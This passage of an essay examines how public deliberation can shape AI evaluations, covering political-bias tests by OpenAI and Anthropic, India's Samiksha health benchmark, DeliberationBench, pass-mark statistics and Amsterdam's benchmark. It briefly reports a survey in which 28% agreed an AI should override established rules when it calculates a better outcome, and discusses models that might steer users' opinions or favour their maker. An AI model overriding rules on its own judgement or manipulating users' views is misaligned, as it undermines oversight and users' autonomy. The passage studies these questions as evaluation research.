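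None of the five tests measured whether the model followed the public's principles, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, and it seems to have scored worse on one of them, OpinionQA, because it did follow them. OpinionQA compares a model's answers to survey questions with those of Americans, and the public's model came out 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give a political opinion. But declining is a plausible way to meet the public's request for a chatbot that was "as unbiased and objective as possible", so a test written from the public's own principles might have counted the same refusals as successes.

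The researchers also wrote their own prompts to look for differences between the models. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained at length why the evidence shows it was real, while the other model refused to answer. Examples like this suggest that the principles changed the model's behaviour, but the researchers picked the examples by hand.

The team published the anonymised votes and the code, so outsiders can check most of the process that turned statements into principles. Anthropic later reported, in its 2024 documentation for the Claude 3 models, that it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's actual constitution.

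*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes a process in which more than 1,500 Americans helped write guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information and wars. GPT-4 drafted the clauses from points of agreement, and experts and the public then revised them. Each run took two weeks and cost about $10,000, and 75% to 81% of the public supported the resulting guidelines. However, the guidelines did not include rules for scoring a model's replies. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) describes an early attempt to develop such rules. Members of the public stated their aims for how a model should respond on mental health, and experts wrote scoring rules to serve those aims.

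### A thousand Americans on political bias

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) has since built two larger systems. Global Dialogues collects opinions about AI from around the world, and Weval is a free platform where people can write and run their own tests of AI models. *Democracy and AI*, CIP's review of its work in 2025, reports six dialogues with more than 10,000 participants in over 70 countries.

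The dialogues mostly produce percentages. For example, 28% of participants agreed that an AI system should override established rules if it calculates a better outcome. An evaluator could build a test from this result, but would first have to decide how to treat the 28% who agreed and what counts as an established rule.

Weval has the opposite problem, because its users write proper test criteria but aren't chosen to represent anyone. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Why You Should Care About AI Evaluations* gives the imaginary example of a doctor in Mumbai who describes cases from her clinic, which the platform turns into a test and runs on popular models. This is a sensible way to find medical mistakes, because a doctor knows much more about joint pain than a random sample of the population does, and a vote would add little. But expert contributions like hers don't show what the public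 would accept.

One exercise was supposed to combine the two. CIP ran what it calls a deliberative process with about 1,000 US liberals, moderates and conservatives on what it would mean for an AI model to be politically unbiased. CIP argues that experts could never write a definition that all sides accept, so the public has to. It reports that the participants identified shared principles around truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It also says the process generated 400 prompts and 107 evaluation criteria, with "over 70% consensus across political groups" on what counts as political bias.

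If that is right, this exercise came closer than any other in this section to taking input from a varied public all the way to a usable test. But CIP's review has only one paragraph on it. The review does not list the criteria, report how any model scored, or explain how CIP recruited the participants, how long they deliberated or who wrote the final wording.

Even the 70% figure is ambiguous. The phrase "across political groups" suggests that support was high in each group, but the figure could also describe overall support. If three equally large groups had endorsed a criterion at rates of 90% for liberals, 80% for moderates and 40% for conservatives, overall support would be 70%, yet most conservatives would not have endorsed it. The figure could also be an average over all 107 criteria, some of which might have divided people sharply. Results for each criterion and each group would show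 which reading is correct.

The names of the two principles also appear in a July 2025 executive order (White House, 2025), which requires federal agencies to buy only language models developed in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles", "Truth-seeking" and "Ideological Neutrality". Participants may well have reached the same two ideas independently, or the organisers may have used the order's terms as a starting point or as labels afterwards. The difference matters because choosing principles is quite a different task from filling in headings supplied by the government.

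### How OpenAI and Anthropic test for the same thing

The two companies published their own tests of political bias in late 2025. Neither company describes any role for a public panel in choosing the criteria, so the tests are a useful comparison with evaluations built from public input.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, many from US party platforms. Each topic has five versions, ranging from liberal and emotionally charged to conservative and emotionally charged. On immigration, the neutral version is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded". Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 thinking, scores each reply from 0 (no bias) to 1.

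Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) instead uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. One request in each pair might ask for an essay in favour of a policy and the other for an essay against it. A Claude model then checks whether the two replies are equally good. This catches bias that is hard to see in a single reply, since an essay for one side may look fine until it is compared with a better one for the other side.

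| Behaviour | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Treating one side better than the other | Penalises a reply that omits or plays down a legitimate view, unless the user asked for one side | Compares depth, engagement and evidence across the two replies |
| Leaving out counterarguments | Part of the criterion above | Counts how often replies acknowledge the other side |
| Refusing to answer | Penalises refusals without a valid reason under OpenAI's own rules | Counts all refusals |
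| Giving the model's own opinion | Penalised | Discouraged in the company's guidelines, but has no score |
| Dismissing the user's view | Penalised | The guidelines ask for respect, but there is no score |
| Amplifying the user's slant | Penalised | No score |
| Getting facts wrong | No score | The guidelines ask for accuracy, but there is no separate score |

Truth-seeking, in the last row, is one of the two principles that CIP reports from its participants. Neither company scores it separately, although Anthropic's grader considers the strength of the evidence in each reply. A model could do quite well on both tests while telling both sides equally convincing falsehoods. Both companies have reasons to keep accuracy separate, since other benchmarks measure it and a mistake about tax rates need not be political. Still, many people would call a chatbot biased if it gave false claims the same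 respect as true ones. It would be useful to know whether any of the 107 criteria address this.

Some of the other rows involve choices that a panel could make as well as any company could. Anthropic scores a model higher when its answer contains an "although" or a "however". A student who asked for a persuasive speech may find such qualifications annoying, while another reader may think a chatbot should never write one-sided political text without a warning. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias and that very different measures might give different results.

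Each company's models did fairly well on its own test. OpenAI found that its GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than their predecessors, whose worst score was 0.138, and that strongly charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity the most. On Anthropic's test of even-handedness, two Claude models scored 94% and 95%, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. The conditions differed slightly, because GPT-5 and Gemini ran without the standing instructions that companies normally give their chatbots, and Anthropic found that such instructions can appreciably change the results.

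OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Because "all responses" includes recipes, homework and computer code, the rate among political responses could be much higher. If 1% of responses were political, for example, up to 1% of those could be biased.

Ordinary Americans judged an earlier set of models less favourably. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 ratings by 10,007 people, who compared anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political issues. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. They rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted and Google's as the most neutral. These people did not deliberate, and the slant they perceived may not have been real, because a true statement can sound partisan. But if members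 of both parties perceive the same slant, a company can't easily dismiss it as one side's complaint.

Results also depend heavily on how the tester sets up the questions. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* repeated a Washington Post experiment under conditions meant to be fairer and more realistic. The effect the Post had reported disappeared, although ChatGPT still leaned slightly left. Readers therefore need to see the prompts to know what "biased" means in a headline, and this applies equally to the 400 prompts from CIP's participants.

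Both companies used a language model as the grader. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on even-handedness in 92% of cases, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other in 85%. The models are more consistent, but this doesn't show that they are more often right, because models trained on much the same text can make the same mistakes. A project in India found signs of this.

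### Samiksha: health questions from Indian users

Samiksha is a joint project of CIP, Microsoft Research India and Karya, an organisation that pays people in low-income communities for data work. Hamna, Bhat and colleagues ran its healthcare test in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam between June and August 2025, and report on it in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2026).

The researchers first interviewed five civil-society organisations that work on health, four of which had already deployed chatbots. The organisations described what people ask and what a good answer looks like. The researchers derived eight topics from the interviews, such as maternal health and care for the elderly, plus a category for everything else.

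Fifteen data workers, five for each language, then wrote 810 questions. All of them were between 19 and 36 years old and used chatbots regularly, and 14 had studied beyond high school. Their questions differ a lot from medical exam questions, so a benchmark made by translating American exams would not contain them. In one, a person with dengue fever asks whether papaya leaves would help, as some people claim. In another, someone has heard from a friend that women who wear jeans at night are less likely to have children. To guide the data workers, the researchers had written sample questions after the interviews, including one from a patient who can't speak freely because her gynaecologist tells her mother everything.

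The organisations had also shared real questions from chatbot logs, and the data workers adapted 260 of them for each language. The researchers left these out of the scoring because many made no sense without the rest of the conversation. The invented questions that remained tend to be less urgent than real ones. The researchers' examples also influenced what people wrote. For instance, a sample question about snakebites led to several about rat bites.

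The scoring rules changed even more. The organisations had stressed that a good reply should start by asking for details, since users often leave them out. They also wanted replies to be reassuring, use familiar language and take the user's family and social situation into account. The final rubric's four criteria are whether the reply is clear, helpful, apparently accurate, and complete without being wordy. The researchers condensed the advice this far partly because the test covered only one reply per question. But a single reply can still ask for details, and one that did might lose marks under this rubric, because the helpfulness criterion requires a reply that "directly addresses the question".

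The organisations also disagreed with each other. One accepted a slightly optimistic answer if it calmed the patient and sent them to a nearby clinic, while another wanted complete facts with references. Four broad criteria can accommodate both views only by letting whoever marks the answers choose between them.

Twenty-three native speakers, 12 of whom had also written questions, rated replies from three models: Sarvam-M from India, Qwen3 from China, and Meta's Llama 3.1. They preferred Qwen3 overall and liked Llama least. The raters were not doctors and found accuracy hard to judge, and Hamna and colleagues conclude that experts need a separate rubric for accuracy and safety.

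The researchers also had GPT-4o and Sarvam-M score the same replies, and both gave nearly all of them close to full marks. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores move together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The two models' scores had a correlation of about 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with the human scores, so a model's scores accounted for less than 2% (0.13 squared) of the variation in the human scores.

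Part of this gap may come from the humans. If they disagreed a lot among themselves, no judge could have matched them closely, and their ratings did vary more in Malayalam than in Hindi. The near-perfect marks also leave the judges little room to separate good replies from mediocre ones. Either way, the choice of judge changed the result: when comparing replies directly, GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M to Qwen3. A health service that relied on it would have picked the model that the users liked less. (Sarvam-M, in its role as judge, showed no favouritism and preferred Qwen3 to itself.)

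People took part in the test as individuals or on behalf of organisations. They were not selected by lottery and did not have to reach a common position. In this respect Samiksha is more like the rubrics for guide canes and sarees than a citizens' panel. It has since grown to more than 25,000 queries in 11 languages and over 100,000 human evaluations, according to CIP's review. The published healthcare study covers only a small part of this.

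### DeliberationBench: opinion change as the yardstick

All of these projects ask people what a good answer looks like. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) instead uses deliberative polls as a standard for judging whether chatbots influence people's political views in a harmful way. It needs such a standard because there is no agreement on which opinions a chatbot should leave people with. If people change their minds in a certain direction after reading balanced materials, questioning experts and arguing with people who disagree, a chatbot that moves people in the same direction is probably less worrying than one that moves them the opposite way.

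The researchers took results from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, with 2,460 participants in total. The polls covered 65 proposals on taxes, benefits, climate, voting and the behaviour of chatbots. The researchers then recruited 4,088 other Americans online and randomly assigned each to one of six models and one of twelve topics. Three quarters talked to the model about their topic, for ten minutes on average. The rest, a control group, talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the relevant proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

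For each proposal, the researchers calculated how far average opinion had moved in the poll and in the chats. The two sets of movements were correlated across proposals, both for the questions on American policy (p = 0.02) and for those on chatbots (p = 0.01). There was no sign of a correlation in the control group, so merely talking to a chatbot does not explain the result.

The p-values mean that a link this strong would be unlikely to appear by chance. They don't measure its strength, and a correlation would be just as high if the chats shifted people's views only half as much as the polls did.

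A correlation between averages can also hide differences in how far apart people's ratings are. Two people who rate a proposal 3 and 7 might rate it 5 and 6 after a deliberative poll, but 3 and 8 after a chat. The average rises from 5 to 5.5 in both cases, but their ratings move closer together after the poll and further apart after the chat.

In the polls on American policy, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points. After the chats it barely changed, widening by 0.03 points. The overall spread of opinion, measured by the standard deviation, fell by 0.13 in the polls and rose by about 0.1 after the chats. That rise was not clearly larger than in the control group (p = 0.07), so it is safer to conclude that chatting failed to bring people together than that it drove them apart.

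Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than human opponents to tell users what they want to hear, but they did not test this. A simpler possibility is that a person alone with a chatbot doesn't meet anyone from the other side. A Republican who spends a weekend with a friendly Democrat may come to see both the proposal and Democrats differently, and ten minutes with GPT-5 can't really replace that experience.

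The six models had similar effects, which the researchers find reassuring. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences between models.

The researchers do not want developers to train models to score well on this benchmark, which is unusual. *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* by Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt explains that a model could move people in the right direction for the wrong reasons, for instance by using faulty arguments or presenting only one side. A developer who rewarded a model for matching the polls might get this result. The model would learn which way opinion is supposed to move on, say, a wealth tax and push users that way, and the users would no longer be making up their own minds.

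Another reason for caution is that a different random sample of citizens might have changed its views differently. A chatbot might also draw on relevant information that the briefing materials left out, in which case disagreeing with the poll would count in its favour. Polls also go out of date, which is why the researchers excluded immigration. They therefore treat a correlation near zero, and especially a negative one, as a reason to look more closely, above all if the model moved people towards views that benefit the company that made it.

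The researchers hope that developers will include the results in model cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Running a new experiment with thousands of people for every release would be impractical, so they plan to use simulated users and recruit real people only if the simulation produces unusual results. Most of the testing would then rely on software that imitates the public, so its reliability would depend heavily on how well the simulation matches new human data.

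DeliberationBench uses the 65 proposals only as topics of conversation, to see how chatbots change people's opinions of them. More than half of the proposals concern chatbots, including one that chatbots "should be predictable and inoffensive by default". The participants in that poll deliberated on how chatbots should behave and then voted, so an evaluator could use their answers more directly, by turning them into criteria and testing whether chatbots comply.

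### Who deliberated, and who used the results

Sorting the projects by who took part and what they did gives a rather different picture from sorting them by how they describe themselves.

| Project | Did organisers select people to represent a population? | Did participants deliberate? | Who wrote the scoring rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Yes, except for people unfamiliar with AI | Barely; they voted on each other's statements | Researchers, who chose existing tests |
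| CIP's political-bias exercise | They included three political groups; CIP gives no further details | Yes, according to CIP | CIP credits the process but names no authors |
| Weval | No | No | Mostly the experts and communities who create each test |
| Samiksha (healthcare) | No | No; they gave interviews or worked on individual tasks | Researchers, on the advice of five organisations |
| DeliberationBench | Yes, in the original polls | Yes, in the original polls | Researchers |

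Only DeliberationBench combines a representative group with well-documented deliberation, but its participants never discussed how to evaluate a model. They discussed taxes and chatbots, and researchers later used their changes of opinion as a standard. The political-bias exercise may combine all the right elements, but the single paragraph describing it doesn't give enough detail to confirm this.

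It is also hard to establish who used the results. CIP's review names Meta, the AI company Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes as users of the Global Dialogues findings. It also reports that Weval evaluations "influenced model tuning, safety decisions, and release planning" in 2025. The review does not identify which model changed, which release a company delayed or which test a government rewrote, so outsiders cannot check these claims. They may still be true, and companies often keep such decisions confidential.

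Some of the connections are easier to verify. Microsoft researchers co-wrote the Samiksha paper, and CIP lists a joint publication with the British institute on whether chatbots improve political knowledge. These publications confirm that the organisations worked together, but not that a public recommendation changed how anyone tests a model.

Anthropic's statement about the disability principle is better evidence, because Anthropic made the change and identified what it changed. However, Anthropic had also co-run the experiment, and the change affected the model's training rather than its evaluation. In a comparable statement about evaluation, a developer or government would name the public exercise and identify a particular test that exists because of it.

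## Who sets the pass mark, and what to do when the public disagrees

A citizens' panel could write every criterion in a test and still not decide which models pass, because that also depends on the pass mark. An assistant that handles 95% of health questions well would pass if the mark were 90% but fail if it were 97%.

Developers currently set such limits mostly for themselves. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that they usually use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safety measures, instead of stating how likely and how severe a harm may be. For example, a company might promise new safeguards once its model can help a novice make a dangerous virus, without stating what chance of an attack it would accept.

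Developers don't necessarily ask anyone else, either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies on how they define their tolerance for risk, and half of that grade depends on whether they consult the public or seek guidance from regulators. One developer scored 0% on this item because there was no evidence that it had done either.

Few experts seem happy to let companies set the pass mark alone. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to rate statements from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that companies alone should set thresholds averaged -1.43, the lowest of all 98 statements. The same statement about governments averaged -0.42. The experts generally wanted several kinds of stakeholder involved, and agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence the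 process (1.54). A parallel public consultation drew only 45 people, at least three of whom had also answered the expert survey, so it is very weak evidence of what the public wants.

### The argument for public criteria

The case for giving the public authority over criteria and pass marks has three premises:

1. Choosing what to measure, and how much failure to tolerate, involves value judgements.
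2. The people whom a model affects should have a say in those judgements.
3. A mini-public can make them well after hearing evidence.

The invented health assistant shows why the first premise is plausible. Suppose it tells 3% of users with urgent symptoms to book a routine appointment. Clinicians can estimate how many of these users will be harmed, but they can't tell from their training whether that harm is acceptable in exchange for giving free midnight advice to people who would otherwise ask nobody. Consistent with this, Schuett and colleagues found that their experts agreed that thresholds need a justification but did not agree on what should justify any particular one.

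Facts and values do not separate cleanly. When clinicians sort questions into "settled" and "conflicting evidence", they are already judging how much evidence is enough. People also revise what they want when they learn what is possible. A panel might demand that the assistant never miss an emergency, then reconsider on learning that this would require sending everyone with a headache to hospital.

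But the argument holds without a clean separation, because evaluators can work out what would happen under several settings and let the panel choose. Suppose an assistant gets 10,000 urgent questions and 10,000 minor ones a month. On its normal setting, it mishandles 300 of the urgent questions and sends 500 people with minor complaints to hospital. On a cautious setting, it mishandles 50 urgent questions and sends 2,500 people with minor complaints to hospital. A panel can debate that choice without knowing how the model was trained. But it has to trust the evaluators' estimates, and evaluators can narrow the decision by leaving out a third setting. The objection therefore identifies a way for experts to steer the result, but the public still has plenty to decide.

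The second premise is that evaluation is a form of power. In *Who Controls AI?*, Tang (2026) argues that the people who govern an AI system are those who set its evaluation, its reward function (what the system learns to aim for) and people's means of challenging it. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, has signed off on such systems. If Tang is right, the people who write the tests govern users who never chose them.

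Voters do, however, choose a parliament, whereas forty people drawn by lot have no constituents and can't be voted out if they get the pass mark wrong. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) points out that safety thresholds for hazardous technology in the United States, including nuclear systems, largely came out of deliberation among elected representatives, regulators and experts. On this view, the country should use the democratic process it already has for deciding how much risk to accept.

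A parliament is unlikely to debate how often a chatbot may hedge about antibiotics. It will leave the question to a regulator or not legislate at all, in which case the developer decides. Without a panel, then, the decision usually falls to officials or companies, and a panel can report to a parliament that remains free to overrule it. Even strong supporters of assemblies want elected governments involved. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026), says that assemblies need official standing, public money and a commitment to act on the results, which only public authorities can provide. The mandate objection is a good reason not to give a panel the final decision, but a much weaker reason to exclude it altogether.

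Deciding who counts as affected is harder when people in a hundred countries use the same model. Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, proposes breaking down the results of a global consultation by region instead of publishing one average. She expects, for example, more emphasis on individual privacy in the West and more on development and control over data in Africa and India. This would show where regions disagree, but somebody would still have to decide which pass mark applies where.

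### What a panel can judge

The third premise faces the most practical objections: ordinary people lack technical knowledge, panels are slow, and some risks have to stay secret. How serious these objections are depends on what the panel is supposed to do.

*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) separates four jobs that people tend to lump together. Assemblies are well suited to the first, saying what society values and how much risk it will bear. The second, working out why a system failed, takes specialists and often has to happen within hours, so assemblies are badly suited to it. The third is choosing the response to an emergency. Assemblies are too slow for that, but they can set limits beforehand that officials must respect. The fourth is judging afterwards whether officials respected those limits, which assemblies can also do. Setting a pass mark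 is mostly the first kind of job. A panel would add nothing to finding out why the health assistant suddenly started to miss strokes, because that is the second kind.

Some evidence suggests that members use what they learn. In 2024, when deepfake adverts (fake videos, often of celebrities) were luring people into scams, Taiwan's digital ministry sent 200,000 random text invitations. By Tang's account, 447 people then questioned experts and deliberated in 44 online groups. Their support for forcing platforms to disclose their algorithms fell by 27.5 percentage points, to 55.6%. People who came only to repeat their opinions would not have moved that far. This doesn't prove that they moved in the right direction. The participants may also have been unusually interested in the subject, since only 0.88% of the invitations led to a valid response.

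A poll would be quicker than public deliberation, but most people have never thought about failure rates for chatbots. Writing about AI regulation, Frazier (2026) points out in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polling gives only broad indications of how people might judge a proposal.

Landemore proposes three tiers to address the problem of speed. AI companies would first use their own chatbots to consult a large part of the world's population, which could produce a draft within months. Online deliberation between people would then improve the draft, and national assemblies, referendums and a global assembly could ratify or replace it. She admits that the first tier would have limited legitimacy, because its participants might not be representative and the models summarising their views are not neutral.

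Citizens may not need to set new pass marks as often as companies release new models, which is every few weeks. Evaluators can write new prompts and keep the limit citizens already set on, for example, how many heart attacks an assistant may miss. They would need to go back to the panel when models start to do something new, such as booking the appointment themselves.

Secrecy is a more serious difficulty. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can help build a biological weapon can't show the prompts to a panel of forty members of the public. Xiyue also worries that giving an assembly the details of a technical incident could create new dangers. A panel could still set a limit on outcomes, such as requiring that a model not make a novice measurably more likely to succeed. Specialists with security clearance could then run the test, but the panel's members could never check whether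 it measures what they meant. The third premise is convincing for health advice, manners and everyday unfairness, but rather weak for weapons.

None of this tells a panel's organisers how to turn its judgement into a number, which takes several further decisions.

### Which figure has to reach the mark

Suppose the panel sets a pass mark of 95% for the health assistant. The evaluator counts a reply as good if it meets every criterion that applies to it, and 190 of the 200 replies are good. That is exactly 95%, so the assistant seems to have passed.

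However, the 200 prompts are only a sample of the questions people might ask, and another 200 would have given a slightly different score. The Wilson interval, a standard statistical method, estimates the range in which the true pass rate plausibly lies. If p is the observed pass rate, n is the number of prompts and z is 1.96 (the usual value for 95% confidence), the limits are:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

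With p = 0.95 and n = 200, the interval runs from about 91.0% to 97.3%. A pass mark of "95%" could refer to the score itself or to either end of the interval, and each reading gives a different test.

| What must reach 95% | Value for this assistant | Result | Good replies needed out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit | 97.3% | Pass | 184 |
| Observed score | 95.0% | Pass | 190 |
| Lower limit | 91.0% | Fail | 197 |

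Requiring only the upper limit to reach the 95% mark approves any assistant that the test can't show to be below it, while requiring the lower limit to reach it approves only assistants that are very probably above it.

The middle rule lets through some assistants that aren't good enough. One with a true pass rate of 92% would still get 190 or more good replies about 7% of the time. If its developer could run the test ten times, with new prompts each time, the assistant would have a roughly even chance of passing at least once. The strict rule would fail an assistant with a true pass rate of 98%, comfortably above what the panel asked for, more than half the time.

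The panel therefore has to decide whether it is worse to approve a bad assistant or to reject a good one. Statisticians can calculate how often each mistake will happen, but not which one matters more. Most people would probably accept the strict rule for emergencies, though they might not accept it for unnecessary hedging.

A larger test makes both mistakes rarer. With 1,900 good replies out of 2,000, the score is still 95%, but the interval narrows to between 94.0% and 95.9%.

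An overall score can also hide where the failures are. The invented test has 40 prompts about urgent problems. If all ten bad replies were among them, the assistant would have failed a quarter of the emergencies and still scored 95%. This is a good reason to give emergencies their own pass mark, but 40 prompts are too few for a demanding one. Even if the assistant got all 40 right, the lower limit would be only 91%. To show with the same confidence that it handles at least 99% of emergencies, a panel would need at least 381 emergency prompts, even if the assistant got every one right.

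The interval covers only sampling error. It assumes that the marks are correct, though an LLM judge's marks are often wrong, and that the prompts resemble what people really ask.

### How the counting rule decides

The panel also has to agree on the criteria, and it will rarely be unanimous. Suppose 200 people vote on whether the test should penalise hedging, and support differs across three groups, such as age bands, language regions or political camps.

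| Group | Share of participants | Support | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 50% | 85% | 85 of 100 |
| Middle | 30% | 80% | 48 of 60 |
| Smallest | 20% | 30% | 12 of 40 |
| Everyone | 100% | 72.5% | 145 of 200 |

The criterion easily passes if the rule requires a majority or two thirds of all participants, but it fails if the rule requires a majority in every group. If the organisers average the three groups' percentages, so that each group counts equally, support is 65%, and the criterion narrowly misses two thirds.

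The choice of groups matters just as much. If the organisers merge the middle and smallest groups, 60 of their 100 combined members are in favour. Both remaining groups then have a majority in favour, so the criterion passes the rule it failed before, even though nobody has changed their vote.

There are good arguments both for requiring an overall majority and for requiring a majority in every group. If the smallest group consists of people with chronic illnesses, who will use the assistant most, it seems wrong to let healthy people outvote them. But requiring a majority in every group lets 28 opponents in that group defeat 145 supporters. Rejecting the criterion isn't neutral, because the test then ignores hedging and developers can do as they like.

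A rule requiring majority support in every group is less reliable when the panel is small. In an assembly of forty, a group that makes up a fifth of the members has only eight people. If 60% of the people they represent support a criterion, a random draw of eight would still fail to produce a majority about 41% of the time, so a veto might result purely from who was selected. Organisers who want such a rule should recruit more people from small groups and correct for their overrepresentation when calculating overall support.

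Organisers should also say, before they know either result, whether they will use the vote taken before deliberation or the one taken after. In Taiwan, support for mandatory disclosure fell from about 83% before deliberation to 55.6% after it, so only the first vote would have met a two-thirds requirement. Organisers should use the later vote, because the purpose of an assembly is to find out what people think after hearing the evidence.

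### Weights can reverse a ranking

An evaluator who wants a single score has to decide how much each criterion counts. For example, an evaluator might score two hypothetical models out of 100 on factuality and on inclusion, which here means treating all kinds of users equally well.

| | Factuality | Inclusion | Total if inclusion counts 70% | Total if factuality counts 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
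| Model A | 90 | 70 | 76 | 86 |
| Model B | 80 | 85 | 83.5 | 81 |

Model B wins by 7.5 points when factuality has a weight of 0.3 and inclusion 0.7, but model A wins by 5 when the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. They tie when factuality has a weight of 0.6. Equal weights, which evaluators often choose because they look neutral, favour model B.

A panel can therefore approve both criteria unanimously and still let whoever picks the weights decide which model wins. Asking members for exact weights may not help much, since few people could say whether they value factuality at 0.55 or 0.65. It would be easier to show members replies from both models and ask which model they would rather have answering their neighbours.

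### Amsterdam's benchmark

The City of Amsterdam ran into several of these problems when it built a test for language models that Dutch civil servants might use. *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) describes how the city chose what to measure and how 31 models performed. The team drew on nine advisers, 18 interviews and a survey of 429 chatbot users. All of these people were insiders, since the advisers and interviewees worked in the organisation and the chatbot was its internal assistant. The exercise therefore shows how to turn stated values into a benchmark, but not how to consult the public.

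The nine advisers included people from the innovation department, AI project managers, policymakers, a diversity and inclusion officer and a sustainability officer. In March 2025 the team sent them a questionnaire, and seven responded. They first answered an open question about what matters when a government uses language models, then rated ten values from 1 to 5. Six gave the top score to inclusion, and five gave it to factuality. Cost averaged 3.7. Knowledge of Dutch culture and of the city's own data came last.

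The most useful result came from a discussion afterwards, and a questionnaire alone would have missed it. Honesty was not one of the ten values, but when the advisers talked about factuality, they said they could accept a model that fails to answer, as long as it is open about its limits. The team made honesty a separate dimension and, because no Dutch test for it existed, wrote one with 530 prompts. Some contain a false premise or leave out necessary information, and others need information that a model can't have.

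The 18 interviews were with data scientists, product owners, managers and policymakers. Interviewees couldn't relate a benchmark score to their own work. They also said raw scores would tempt them to pick the highest-scoring model, even if another were just as good in practice and better in other respects. The public overview therefore shows quality as one of five levels. Some teams also wanted more political guidance on choosing models for sensitive projects.

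The 429 chatbot users answered questions similar to the advisers' but had different priorities. Quality and factuality came first by a large margin, and inclusion and sustainability scored much lower than they had with the advisers. Samson and colleagues did not investigate why, but they suggest that users concentrate on getting tasks done and may not yet know about the wider risks.

That may be true, but there are other explanations. People who work with the chatbot may know better than their managers how much harm a wrong answer can do. And a board that includes an inclusion officer and a sustainability officer is likely to rate inclusion and sustainability highly. The team used the survey mostly to check that it had not missed anything crucial, so the 429 survey replies shaped the benchmark far less than seven questionnaires and a series of meetings did. The team recommends giving users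 more weight next time.

The final framework has six dimensions: energy consumption, social bias, factuality, honesty, openness about training data, and cost. Feasibility also influenced the choice. Inclusion was narrowed to social bias related to age, disability, gender and origin, although the city recognises sixteen grounds of discrimination. Energy use was a joint top priority, but the team could not measure it for closed commercial models because their owners don't reveal enough about their equipment. To save energy, the team also aimed for benchmarks of only 100 to 1,000 items. This makes scores less precise, but the team thinks a difference of one percentage point rarely matters for a city's decisions.

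No model was best at everything. OpenAI's GPT-5 came first on factuality, with 0.76 out of 1, and last on honesty, with 0.14. Its predecessor GPT-4o scored 0.43 on honesty, and Mistral Small, a much smaller French model, scored 0.41. These are older models, and the team turned their step-by-step reasoning off or down as far as possible, so the scores are a poor guide to current ones. But if the advisers hadn't added the honesty dimension in conversation, GPT-5 would have looked like an excellent choice.

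The overview doesn't combine the dimensions into a total, so each reader has to decide how much weight to give each one. Those weights can change which model ranks higher. GPT-5 is at level 4 for factuality and level 1 for honesty, while Mistral Small is at level 3 for both. If the levels are treated as ordinary numbers, GPT-5 comes out ahead on these two dimensions only when factuality counts for more than two thirds of the total. Samson and colleagues warn that reducing even a single dimension, such as honesty or bias, to one score is problematic in theory. They did it so that people without technical training could use the results, and they recommend using the overview to draw up a shortlist, then testing those models on the actual task.

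### When the disagreement doesn't go away

More discussion might not have led Amsterdam's advisers and chatbot users to agree, and it might not resolve any disagreement among the health panel's members over how much hedging is too much. Eventually the evaluator has to decide how to handle a disagreement that both sides fully understand.

One possibility is to report a separate score for each group. The health assistant might score 91% by the standard of members who like caution and 64% by the standard of those who don't. This shows the disagreement openly and takes little extra work, provided that each group marks enough replies. It works well for a buyer who knows which users to expect. It is less useful to a regulator, who must either approve or reject the assistant and would need another rule for combining the two scores.

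Minimum protections are better suited to that decision. They are floors that a model must reach on each important criterion, however well it does on the others. A floor of 75 for inclusion eliminates model A at any weighting, because its 90 for factuality can't make up for its 70 for inclusion. People who disagree about weights may still agree on a floor, because they can decide what nobody should have to put up with without settling which criterion matters more.

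Floors can also rule out every model. Of the 31 models in Amsterdam's table, five reached level 4 for factuality, and only one of these, GPT-4o, also reached level 3 for honesty. GPT-4o was the most expensive model in the table and had no energy figure, so a city that required both levels and a known energy use would have had no model to buy. It would be sensible to keep floors for serious harms, such as missed emergencies, and to check them against real results before making them binding.

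For matters of taste, a certifier could offer several certificates. An assistant might earn one for "cautious" health advice, one for "plain" advice or both, but each would require the same minimum standard for handling emergencies. A clinic for anxious patients could then choose an assistant with a different certificate than a sports club would. None of the projects described so far has tried this. It would require more tests, and developers would presumably seek whichever certificate was easiest to get.

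Profiles also make sense only when the person who chooses one is the person it affects. A landlord who screens tenants with a model should not be able to pick a profile with a relaxed standard for racial bias, since the tenants would bear the consequences.

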